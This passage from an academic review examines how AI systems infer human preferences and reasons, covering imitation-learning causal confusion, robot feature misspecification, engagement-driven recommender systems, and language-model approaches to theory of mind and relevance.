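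*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) reports this weakness in three networks modelled partly on the ToMnet. Each test shows eight short videos of a shape moving around a grid, followed by a sensible ending and an odd one. A network passes if the odd ending differs more from its predictions, so guessing scores 50%. In one test, a shape repeatedly goes to the same object in roughly the same place, and then the two objects change places. Infants of five and nine months who watched a similar scene with a hand and two toys expected the hand to reach for the same toy in its new place. The networks scored 26%, 48% and 48%. The lowest-scoring network had learned to predict that the shape would go to the familiar place, and the other two mostly predicted that it would go to whichever object was closer.

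The networks failed these tests even though their training had included 10,000 episodes in which a shape consistently preferred one of two objects, and they had learned to predict those episodes. In the training episodes, both objects lay right beside the shape. In the test the objects were farther away, and what the networks had learned about distance overrode the preference. All three networks scored over 99% on a test of whether a shape would take a short path to its goal. Two of them also predicted short paths for shapes that had just been wandering inefficiently, whereas infants don't expect short paths from such shapes. The networks had learned that distance matters, but had not learned to recognise when something else matters more.

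One remedy is to build in more assumptions about how agents act. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions for robotics and control* (2021) argues that networks like the ToMnet probably need such assumptions. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) applies a model of this kind to the infant tests. The model separates what is true of agents in general from what is true of a particular agent. Adding assumptions may well improve predictions, but the designer then supplies part of what the model was supposed to learn from training.

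More recent networks have also learned mainly from tasks that determine in advance what is relevant. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) describes a network trained only on what one person believes in stories like Maxi's, then tested on beliefs about other people's beliefs. Generalising from one to the other would be an achievement, but it would not show that the network could tell which events in an ordinary afternoon affect someone's beliefs, because each story is about an object that moves while somebody is away.

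### Mistaking an effect for a reason

A system that learns to imitate a person has to work out, from recordings of the person's surroundings and actions, which parts of the surroundings led to the actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example of how this can fail. A network learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking and not the reason for it.

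The rule "brake when the dashboard light is on" matches recordings of a human driver very well. Suppose the driver holds the brake for 50 video frames at a time, and the light comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal. The rule is then right in 49 of the 50 frames, and wrong again for one frame when the driver releases the pedal. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so the car never starts braking. If the designer covers the dashboard, the network has to rely on the view of the road and learns to brake for pedestrians.

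*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) explains the difference in terms of probability. Given that the light is on, the driver is almost certainly braking. But if somebody switched the light on by hand, the driver would brake no more often than usual. The network has to learn how the driver would respond to a change in the surroundings, and it cannot learn this from recordings in which the light and braking always go together.

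De Haan and colleagues produced the same fault in computer games by adding the player's previous move to the picture as a small number. In Pong, a network that received the number predicted the expert's recorded moves better than one that did not, but it played worse. They also cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained two networks to drive in a realistic video game and gave one of them the car's recent positions as well.

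| Measure | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

A company that chose between these networks by how well they predicted human drivers would have picked the one that crashed more. The result also shows why giving a system every available fact does not solve the relevance problem, since each extra fact is another that might accompany the action by coincidence.

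De Haan and colleagues propose a way for the system to find out which factors matter. With *n* factors in the picture, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, which is over a billion for the 30 factors they used in Pong. They train one network that can act on any of these sets. Then they either ask the expert what to do in situations where the sets lead to different actions, or let the network play using different sets and compare the scores. To avoid trying every set, they separately estimate how much each factor contributes to success. In Pong, their method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number.

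This is a good example of a system learning what is relevant, since nobody told it to ignore the number. But it had to experiment to do so, and in the video games asking the expert did not work, so it had to play and compare scores. An observer at a bus stop can seldom run an equivalent experiment, such as sending the same bus past again without the man on it. The method also gives one answer, for every situation, about whether a factor affects the expert. This suits Pong, where the expert always responds to the ball and never to the number. But if the holism of relevance is correct, almost any fact about a bus could affect the woman on some day, so the method would have to keep nearly every factor.

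In this example, the system may instead have no record of the reason for braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the road hazard as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. A driver may brake on hearing a siren, while the network receives only images. Experiments could still show that the light is not the reason, but the network could not identify the siren by selecting among parts of the image.

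Learned reward functions can have the same fault. Suppose people compare pairs of bus journeys and always prefer the quicker one, and the quicker buses all happen to be red. A reward for red buses fits these comparisons as well as a reward for speed does. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments in which this confusion occurred in three robot tasks, even with many comparisons. When people tried to make their demonstrations instructive, the system needed fewer examples, but it could still make the same mistake with every way of collecting preferences.

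### Corrections that do not fit any feature

A person working beside a robot can correct it by pushing its arm. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk and has features for the length of its path and its distance from a laptop. If the person pushes the arm away from the laptop, the robot can increase the weight on that feature and plan a new path. If the person pushes the arm away from their own body, neither feature explains the correction.

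Bobu and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the robot a way to detect when none of its explanations fits what a person did. The robot estimates which explanation is best and how well that explanation fits. The second estimate, called *situational confidence*, works like β in the noisy choice rule. When people's demonstrations kept the robot's arm away from their bodies and the robot had no feature for distance from people, every set of weights explained the demonstrations badly, so its confidence was low. The robot could then avoid drawing a firm conclusion from those demonstrations.

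The bus stop example illustrates the calculation. Suppose the woman boards ten blue buses and refuses ten red ones, and half the buses of each colour are crowded. A model whose only feature is crowding can at best give each choice a probability of 0.5, so the probability of all 20 choices is about one in a million. A model that includes colour might give each choice a probability of 0.95, and the whole series a probability of 0.36. A system with only the first model cannot make this comparison, because it has no feature for colour, but it can calculate that its predictions are no better than chance.

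Poor predictions alone do not show that a model is missing a feature, since a person choosing at random would also be hard to predict. Physical corrections make randomness a less likely explanation, because people rarely push a robot's arm for no reason. Someone watching a stranger at a bus stop lacks this advantage, because the stranger is not trying to inform them.

A more serious limitation is that a known feature can stand in for the missing one. Bobu and colleagues describe a case in which the person sits close to the laptop, so moving the robot's arm away from one also moves it away from the other. The robot can then attribute the demonstration to avoiding the laptop, and it has no evidence that a feature is missing. Further demonstrations in the same arrangement would make it more confident in that explanation. The mistake shows only when the person moves to another chair. A robot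 can therefore detect a missing feature only if that feature sometimes varies independently of the features the robot already has.

*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes between features a robot lacks and features it has learned wrongly. A robot may have learned what "near the laptop" means in one room and apply it badly in another. It can analyse how people correct its path around the laptop to estimate what is wrong with the feature, and then adapt it. If the feature is missing, the robot has to add it, and a person may have to teach it.

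### Putting the feature into words

When a person tells a robot to keep the coffee away from the laptop, they name the object that matters, so the robot has much less to infer about what is relevant. If they only pushed its arm, the reason could be the laptop, their sleeve or a draught from the window.

The robot can also start the exchange. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot tells people which feature it is unsure about before asking for new demonstrations. A user study tests whether this explanation leads to better demonstrations and makes them less tiring to give. It compares the explanation with asking for demonstrations alone, and with leaving people to work out the problem from what the robot does. Participants practise with a case about coffee, then teach the robot about distance from a person and from a laptop.

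This approach is promising for a robot that has a feature but not enough evidence about how much it matters. People who know that the laptop is in question can show the robot several paths that differ mainly in their distance from it, which deals with the problem of the person sitting beside the laptop. But the robot produces the explanation by inserting the feature's name into a fixed template, so a robot with no feature for the laptop could not produce one about it.

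Language can also affect which features a network learns. Aru and colleagues describe research in which an agent was also trained to explain its own behaviour in words. Training on explanations that the researchers had generated artificially pushed the agent towards features that still worked in new situations, and in some cases helped it identify what caused what. A system that learns to drive by imitation might similarly benefit from recordings with comments such as "braked because a pedestrian stepped out". Whoever writes the comment has already recognised the pedestrian as the reason, so the system learns from that person's judgement of relevance as well as from the driving.

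### What a click reveals

Recommender systems are the most widely used systems that infer what people want from what they do. They choose which posts, videos or products to show, usually by predicting what a user will click on, share or watch. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that designers want these systems to identify preferences, but the systems predict clicks, and people can click without thinking.

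Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. That February, the researchers recruited 806 users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the tweets from both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

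The comparison with the newest tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows only angry accounts, any selection of their tweets will be angry. The table gives the algorithm's effect relative to the newest tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings of the newest tweets varied.

| What participants rated | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
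| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets than when the newest came first, so their behaviour suggested that they preferred the algorithm. When asked, however, users liked its choices very slightly more overall and its political choices less. The differences are modest, but a system that had correctly learned what its users wanted to see should have done better than a chronological list.

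People's answers are not a perfect record of their preferences either. Someone may enjoy political fights but not want to admit it. Milli and colleagues also ranked each user's tweets by the user's answers. This selection contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. There were only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so the result may not hold for a platform that can choose from thousands.

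A more recent study of X suggests a source of some of the error. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' values (a correlation of 0.30), while posts that the algorithm promoted tended to go against them (−0.15).

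Likes and reposts correlated with people's values at between 0.22 and 0.41, while the correlations for replies were −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People often reply to a post to argue with it, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the algorithm treats an argument as a sign of interest, it will show the user more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues regard this explanation as plausible but still in need of a causal test. The data on what participants themselves liked and replied to came from only 149 people.

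### How the setting of a choice changes its meaning

The same action can be better evidence of what someone wants in one setting than in another. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue that algorithms go wrong when they learn from choices people make automatically. Snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than considered ones, and people may not endorse them afterwards. An algorithm that treats snap decisions as preferences will repeat the prejudice in the posts it offers, and the user will then make more snap decisions among those posts.

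Agan and colleagues tested this idea on two Facebook algorithms. News Feed learns from people's reactions to friends' posts, which are quick and take little thought. People You May Know learns from whom people choose as friends, which usually takes more thought. They found that News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. They detected no such bias in People You May Know.

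This is what their account predicts, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways, since one ranks posts and the other ranks people. An experiment that varied only how automatically people chose would be better evidence. In 2025, Agan and colleagues registered an online trial to test whether more automatic behaviour leads to greater error.

The argument also requires a way to tell what people really prefer. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, the researchers accept that nobody can know this for certain, and use "preferences" as shorthand for considered choices. This convention is reasonable, but it is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. Considered choices are also not necessarily less biased. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by users' answers reduced the number of posts from political opponents, whereas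 Agan and colleagues found less bias where people chose with more thought. The results may differ because people endorse favouring their own political side but disown favouring their own race or religion.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the setting of a choice can bias the data as well as add noise. Hurried clicks are biased in a particular direction, so averaging them gives a precise estimate of the bias instead of removing it. If hurried people clicked at random, a designer could lower β for those clicks, and enough data would average out the errors. As with the buyer's social security digits, the designer has to decide whether to count the influence of hurry as a preference or a mistake.

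### Which failures more data would repair

Some of the failures came from too little data. The ToMnet could not predict an agent's favourite object before it had any record of that agent, and its predictions improved with each further episode. The networks that confused distance with preference, and the driving model that relied on the brake light, needed more varied data. Their images already showed object identities and pedestrians, but the recordings lacked cases such as preferred objects at a distance, or a brake light that came on while nobody was braking, so more of the same data would have confirmed the wrong rules.

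*Missing features* caused the failure of the robot that had no measure of distance from people, and would cause a driving network to fail if it could not register a siren. Even perfectly varied data would not have led these systems to the person's reason, though it would at least have made their predictions poor enough to reveal that something was missing. In each of the robot studies, the missing feature then had to be identified by a person or found in a list that a person had drawn up.

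Recommender systems have a different problem, because the behaviour they record does not show the user's reason for it. One user may reply to a post because she is delighted by it and another because she is furious, but a system that counts replies records the same event for both. A hurried click may have no motivating reason, only a cause such as a bright picture. More clicks would not help, and neither would a longer description of the post, since both users may have replied to the same one.

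The line between missing features and uninformative behaviour depends on what a system records. If the system analysed the words of the replies, it could often tell delight from fury, and the reason would become available. At the bus stop, a travel card records that the woman boarded the 9.15 but not that she let the 9.05 go. A camera would record that she waited. Neither would record that she has no ticket for the earlier bus and owes money to a man on it. To find out which of these kept her at the stop, someone would probably have to ask her.

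## Language models as a source of candidate reasons

People have written down many reasons for what they did, in letters, novels, court records and online forums. Large language models are trained on such text, so their training data contains far more reasons for missing a bus than a designer would think to list. A language model asked why a woman might let her bus go can suggest a full bus, a forgotten ticket, a friend on the way or a passenger she would rather avoid.

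In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) argue that language models can "sidestep the frame problem" in theory of mind. Ordinary inverse planning requires researchers to define the possible mental states in advance. A language model can instead draw plausible ones from what it has learned about language and the world. Jara-Ettinger had similarly suggested using a network to propose mental states and a slower model to evaluate them.

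Part of the claim is true, since nobody has to write a theory of relevance or a list of reasons before such a system can run. But it still relies on a list, which the language model now generates. The system avoids the problem of relevance only if these lists usually include the considerations people acted on.

### Proposing explanations and weighing them

The method has four steps:

1. The language model writes a list of hypotheses about what the person wants. It can also estimate how probable each one is beforehand.
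2. The model receives a description of the person's situation, including what the person can see. It takes each hypothesis separately and reasons about what the person would do if it were true.
3. The model turns this reasoning into a probability for each possible action.
4. When the person acts, the program uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis. The results become the starting probabilities for the next action.

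In ordinary inverse planning, a planner calculates the probabilities in the third step from a reward function. Here the language model estimates them directly, so the designer doesn't need to specify rewards or features. In an earlier hybrid by Ying and colleagues, which modelled a person and a robot fetching gems, GPT-3 only estimated how likely the person was to phrase an instruction in a certain way. The hybrid's inferences correlated with people's at 0.96, but the four gems were the only goals it could infer.

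The newer method relies on a language model to determine what is relevant at two steps. The first is listing explanations, because an explanation missing from the list still has a probability of zero. The second is estimating how someone with a given reason would act, for instance whether a woman avoiding a creditor would still board the last bus of the night. The designer has supplied no principles for such cases.

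Asking the model for more hypotheses is a good way to find fairly unusual reasons but a poor way to find very unusual ones. Suppose that each hypothesis the model writes has an independent 2% chance of being the debt. A list of 20 would include the debt about a third of the time, and a list of 100 would include it 87% of the time. For a rarer reason, such as a boycott of the company that runs the red buses, the chance might be one in 10,000, and a list of 100 would include it only about 1% of the time. Longer lists also take more computation, because the model has to reason about every hypothesis again at each step.

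### The restaurant tests

Gelpí and colleagues first tested the method on a version of the food-truck study. A person moves through connected rooms that lead to a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. They walk past the Chinese restaurant, go far enough to see whether the Japanese one is open, then turn back and eat Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it was open, the route does not suggest a strong preference.

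GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes, and each method ran ten times on each version of the story. The table shows how much probability each method gave to the best explanation when the Japanese restaurant was closed. It also shows the total probability given to three hypotheses that fitted the route when the restaurant was open, such as that the person was choosing at random. The last row shows the scores if all 20 hypotheses had the same probability.

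| Method | Restaurant closed | Restaurant open |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with Bayes' rule | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt (reasoning in steps) | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct (repeated rounds of reasoning) | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion (reviewing earlier answers) | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Plain prompt | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| Equal probabilities | 5% | 15% |

ReAct and Reflexion became more confident that the person preferred Chinese food, which the person ate in the end. They gave too little weight to the person's walk past the Chinese restaurant. The full method performed much better because it evaluated each hypothesis separately and tracked what the person could see.

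This is a large improvement in weighing explanations, but it has little to do with the frame problem. The plain prompt included the same 20 hypotheses as the full method used, so the difference between 1.2% and 48.4% cannot come from better hypotheses. The researchers had also already selected the relevant facts. Their prompt listed the rooms, the connections between them, the restaurants and where each restaurant was visible from. It also included the fact that restaurants were occasionally closed, and described the task as working out how much the person liked three types of food. The researchers requested hypotheses that ranked the three foods by how much the person liked them. Only six rankings are possible, so a list of 20 would very likely include the right one.

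The second study used one list of hypotheses throughout and tested seven language models on ten routes. It compared their conclusions with those of an ideal observer that applied Bayes' rule to an exact model of the rooms. GPT-4o's conclusions correlated with the ideal observer's at 0.94 with the full method and 0.22 with the plain prompt. For Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model, the correlations were 0.55 and −0.11. GPT-3.5's correlation was 0.62 when a program applied Bayes' rule to its estimates, but −0.02 when the model combined them itself.

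Neither study included human participants. Gelpí and colleagues infer that the method matches human intuitions because people's judgements were close to an ideal observer's in similar experiments. This inference is reasonable for restaurants and sight lines, which those experiments covered. Gelpí and colleagues did compare the method with people on a separate set of 300 scenarios about someone searching a flat for an object. With GPT-4, the method identified the searcher's goal 67.5% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-4 alone and 74% for people. When the searcher had a false belief about where things were, the method scored 46.6% and people scored 76.7%.

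### Working out what Alice likes to eat

The third study is closer to ordinary life. Carol is booking a restaurant for a surprise party and has to work out what her colleague Alice likes by watching her choose lunch four times. Another language model, Gemma 2, played Alice. GPT-4o, in Carol's role, wrote 20 hypotheses about Alice's tastes and, for each lunch, six things she might do. Alice's actual choice might not be among the six, so the program compared the description of her choice with each of them and weighted their probabilities by similarity.

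Alice chose food she particularly liked only once, when she had Thai food. The other times, her circumstances prevented it. For example, one day she was in a small town that had only fast food, coffee and doughnuts, and on another she was ill. The full method gave a combined probability of 37% to the hypotheses that she loved Thai food and that she loved Indian food, both true. The plain prompt gave these less than 5% and put 62% on three other hypotheses, that she liked comfort food, was careful with money or preferred simple home cooking.

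The language model had therefore correctly estimated that a sick person's plain lunch reveals little about her tastes. No designer had written a rule about illness and food, and a fixed set of features might easily have left illness out. This result is the paper's best evidence for the claim about the frame problem.

However, the description of that day already stated that Alice was clearly feeling very sick and needed something plain to settle her stomach. The model had to use this fact but did not have to find it among dozens of others or notice that Alice looked pale. All the hypotheses were also about diet, because the prompt asked for Alice's favourite foods. If she avoids the sushi counter because her former husband works there, the method can only conclude that she dislikes sushi. One hypothesis was that her favourite cuisine was "completely unexpected and unknown to you". It ended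 with a probability of 5.7%, close to the 5% it would have had if all 20 were equally likely. Including this hypothesis kept the possibility open, but the method could not identify the cuisine.

### Choosing the variables as well as the hypotheses

Gelpí and colleagues chose in advance to have their system look for preferences. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead selects which mental states to include. For each question, a language model extracts the observable facts from a story and proposes a small model of the person, such as one with a belief but no goal. The language model also suggests a few possible values for each mental state, discards unlikely ones and estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires.

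If the answer is still uncertain, the program tries adding another mental state or looking further back in the story. It scores each version of the model as follows:

> Utility = −(uncertainty about the answer) − α × (number of mental states in the model)

The number α is the penalty for each additional mental state. In one story, Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague replaces it with almond milk while she is busy. The first model gives a probability of 0.5 to each answer about what Noor believes is in the jug, so the uncertainty is one bit. After the program adjusts the model, the probability of oat milk rises to 0.9 and the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits. The adjustment is worth making if its total penalty is less than this reduction of about 0.53 bits.

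AutoToM, using GPT-4o, answered an average of 82.4% of questions correctly across five sets of mindreading tests. GPT-4o alone scored 63.4%, and the best of the reasoning models tested, which work through a problem before answering, scored 74.2%. Zhang and colleagues also gave the systems written descriptions of scenes from Baker and colleagues' maze and food-truck studies. The table gives the correlations between the systems' answers and people's original judgements.

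| Judgement | AutoToM | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the maze | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Desire, food trucks | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Belief, food trucks | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The reasoning models did slightly better than AutoToM in the maze, where the figure can see everything, but AutoToM did better when the student's view was limited. AutoToM came close to the 0.91 and 0.78 that Baker and colleagues had achieved with a model they built for these scenes, even though it had to build its own.

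AutoToM's choice of mental states is still limited in two ways. First, it can add only those on a short list: goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other people's minds. This list may be broad enough, since a debt can appear as the content of a belief, but the language model still has to suggest that content. Second, the utility formula rewards confidence whether or not the answer is correct. The model that could not represent the woman's boycott assigned almost all its probability to a false explanation, and a system that looks for more mental states only while its uncertainty is high would stop there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the program sometimes fails to identify a mental state as relevant.

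### A new model for every question

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, address the frame problem most directly. They suggest that people answer a question by building a small mental model that contains only what seems relevant, and then reasoning carefully within it. In their notation, K is everything a person knows, K′ is the part they select, τ is the problem and A is the answer. A good selection satisfies:

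> P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | τ, K)

Reasoning from the selected knowledge K′ should thus give nearly the same answer as reasoning from all of K. The difficulty is to find K′ without first working through K, and Dennett's robot R2D1 failed because it could not do this.

In their system, the language model Llama 3.1 70B makes the selection. It translates the observations and questions into fragments of a computer program, describes in words what other background knowledge matters, and lists which factors depend on which. At these stages it writes several versions and scores them using a different prompt, and the system keeps the best. The model then writes a complete program that represents the situation, and a standard algorithm calculates the probabilities. The system contains no principles of relevance apart from whatever the language model has learned and the examples in its prompts.

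Wong and colleagues tested the system on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Participants read who had won and lost, then judged, for example, how strong an athlete was, how much effort they had made and who would win next. In the first experiment, 78 participants read stories that explained how strength and effort affect results. In the second, 80 participants had to supply most of this explanation themselves.

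The third experiment introduced facts that the researchers had not planned. Twenty people invented details that would change their own predictions about a match, and another 20 judged the stories. In one story, an athlete had just had an energy drink, and in another, someone had pulled a shoulder muscle. The system wrote programs in which the drink increased pulling strength by 30% and the injury reduced it by 30% in later matches.

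In all three experiments, the system's average judgements generally agreed with people's about as well as two randomly chosen halves of the participants agreed with each other. Its advantage over the same language model answering alone was greatest in the third experiment, where the researchers could not include a hand-built model because their models could not represent energy drinks. For the biathlon, though, the language model alone did about as well as the full system. Human judgements also varied a lot, which makes the agreement between the two halves easier to match.

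The third experiment comes closer than the restaurant tests to showing that a system can learn what matters, because nobody had told it how an energy drink affects a rope-pulling contest. But the people who invented the details were asked for ones that would change their predictions, so every added fact was relevant and the system only had to work out how. A harder test would also include irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the athletes' shirts.

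The programs also stayed close to the examples in the prompt. The system had trouble representing that an injury affects later matches but not earlier ones until the researchers supplied an example of events in order. It could then apply the idea to new cases. Similarly, a system might apply the idea of a debt to many situations but still have trouble with a kind of reason that its examples do not contain.

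*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) extends this approach to pictures combined with text. Its system also builds a new model of the agent and the surroundings for each situation, and it matched human judgements better than the alternatives tested.

Wong and colleagues suggest that language models may be relatively good at retrieving relevant knowledge and relatively bad at combining it consistently. For example, when a fast athlete lost once to a slower one, the language model alone sometimes reversed its assessment of both, despite all the earlier results. The restaurant tests fit this suggestion, since the language model had the right hypothesis available but gave it a probability of 1.2%. However, all these comparisons use language models from 2025 or earlier, and Wong and colleagues expect reasoning models to do better. If newer models can combine evidence well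 without help, the hybrids will be useful mainly because people can inspect the list of considerations they used.

### Testing language models on their own

Early tests of language models used the false-belief stories that psychologists give to children. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, tested GPT-4 on two kinds. According to PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, GPT-4 solved 90% of the stories like the one about the Smarties box and 60% of those like the one about Maxi's chocolate.

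In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such stories made GPT-3.5 fail. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", but the bag is transparent, so the person who finds it can see the popcorn. The model still predicted that the person would believe the bag contained chocolate. It had apparently learned how such stories usually go and failed to account for the transparent bag.

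More recent models have largely overcome this weakness. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, since newer models might have seen the originals in training. They gave these and several older tests to reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude and Grok-4, and asked for explanations as well as answers. The reasoning models handled altered stories and reworded prompts consistently better. De Haan and colleagues think the models have become more reliable at finding the correct answer, rather than acquiring a new way of reasoning about minds.

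Reliability is valuable for the relevance problem however a model achieves it. But a story of four or five sentences has hardly any room for irrelevant facts, so a careful reader who is told that the bag is transparent will suspect that this matters. The tests therefore show that recent models use a relevant fact when it is one of very few, which is easier than finding it among many.

### When the important fact goes unstated

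The stories in SimpleToM leave more for the reader to infer. For example, a shopper might carry a closed packet of mouldy food to the till. The story doesn't mention that she can't see the mould, because readers already know that packets hide their contents. The three questions are whether she is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or complain, and whether her behaviour was reasonable.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave these stories to three fairly small models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the questions about awareness correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Its behaviour score was below the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers because it usually predicted that people would act on facts they did not know. Adding a reminder about the person's mental state to the prompt raised this score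 to 63.2%. A small amount of extra training on a related question raised it to 69.7%.

The model could therefore work out that the shopper didn't know about the mould, but it usually failed to use this when predicting what she would do. Asking whether she is aware of the mould directs the model to the relevant fact, and so does the reminder. A person who tells a robot that the laptop matters gives it the same kind of help. Testing a system by asking directly what someone believes can make it look better at judging relevance than it is.

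Other kinds of help had mixed effects. When Saxena and colleagues showed Llama a related question with its answer, its score for behaviour rose to 66%, but its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14%. GPT-oss-20B, a larger model, reached 73.4% for behaviour and 42.2% for judgement after seeing answered questions about unrelated stories. The models may have some of the necessary knowledge and need help to apply it, but the improvement doesn't prove this because the answered examples also supply information. These models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what language models in general can do.

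*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) reports tests in which models had to choose a strategic action based on what each player knew. Their scores fell when a story included more changes in what the players knew, but not when it simply included more events. Most models did much better when the prompt listed what each player knew, even though the ordinary prompt contained the same information. Reasoning models usually wrote such a list themselves before acting.

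This suggests that the models had more trouble keeping track of who knew what than handling more text. Dennett's robot R1D1, by contrast, would have done worse with every extra event. Even so, the prompts determined what kind of fact mattered, which was a player's knowledge. Someone watching a person at a bus stop hasn't been told whether to look for beliefs, debts, superstitions or a sore foot.

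*Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test that is less restricted in this respect. The model must infer the thoughts of people who hide their feelings, say one thing and do another, or state intentions they do not have. It then lists possible thoughts with a probability for each. Its score is the sum of each probability multiplied by how closely that thought matches a reference answer. A model that gives 0.6 to the right thought and 0.4 to one that is half right would score 80%. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 70.25%, and a system built for such tasks scored 81.92%.

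These are good scores on a difficult task with no fixed list of answers. But they measure how well a model's answers match a reference interpretation of what each person was thinking. If that interpretation is the one most people would give, a model can score well by giving it too, even if the person was thinking something else.

### Human relevance or common explanations?

These results may show that language models have learned which facts matter to people, and when, from text describing debts, illnesses, friendships and journeys and what people did about them. This would explain why models treated Alice's illness and the energy drink sensibly, and why reasoning models succeeded on altered stories. It would not show that they have a tacit theory of relevance, since they might respond to relevant facts without containing any general principles about them.

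On the other reading, language models mainly reproduce explanations that people commonly give. A full bus, a late friend and a lost ticket are common reasons for waiting, so a model that suggested them would often be right. It would do badly with people who have unusual reasons, and might wrongly attribute a common reason to them. Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may propose stereotyped hypotheses. One of the 20 hypotheses about Alice was that her family came from Greece and she therefore loved souvlaki, gyros and baklava, although nothing in her description suggested this.

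The training text also has gaps. People more often write about a quarrel on a bus than about an uneventful ride, so how often a reason appears in text is a poor guide to how often people act on it. Writers can also mention only the influences they know about. The shoppers who preferred the garments on the right would have written about the quality of the cloth. A language model trained on their accounts would learn the reasons people give, which is useful for finding motivating reasons but much less useful for finding other causes of behaviour.

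*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) provides some evidence about how general a model's knowledge is. The researchers gave GPT-4o a person's action and some of the person's mental states, and asked it to infer the rest in two settings, one about containers and one about films. Its inferences about beliefs in one setting predicted those in the other well, with a correlation of 0.78, but its inferences about desires, or about beliefs and desires together, did not. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has no general representation of mental states. This fits the second reading better than the first, but GPT-4o is an old model, and someone who thinks relevance depends on subject matter would also expect some differences between containers and films.

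Average scores cannot settle the matter, because if 90 out of 100 people at a bus stop are waiting for a common reason, a system that recognises only common reasons can score 90%. Showing that a model fails on people with unusual reasons is not enough either, because human observers often fail on them too.

Each of the two readings may be right about different cases. Nichols and Stich's Jack could predict what Pam would think about kongs once someone had told him her beliefs, and a language model could probably do the same. An unusual person is much harder to understand when the observer has to discover the unusual belief from a few actions and a lot of background information.

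### An experiment that could separate them

The experiment would need real people whose reasons are known. Researchers could ask several hundred volunteers to keep a private diary for a month, recording why they made certain decisions straight after making them. For each decision, the researchers would compile a file of perhaps a hundred true facts about the person and the situation. One volunteer's file might include her job, her route, the weather, a man on her bus, her debt and what she had for lunch. The language model would read the file and a plain description of what she did, then explain why she did it, without a list of possible answers or a hint about what kind of fact to look for. The diaries would be new, so the model could not have seen the cases in training.

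Other people would sort the volunteers' reasons into common and rare ones without seeing the model's answers. The files would have to support the common and rare reasons equally well. The researchers could check this by asking people who knew the volunteers well to explain the same decisions. Strangers would also read the files, so that the model could be compared with humans.

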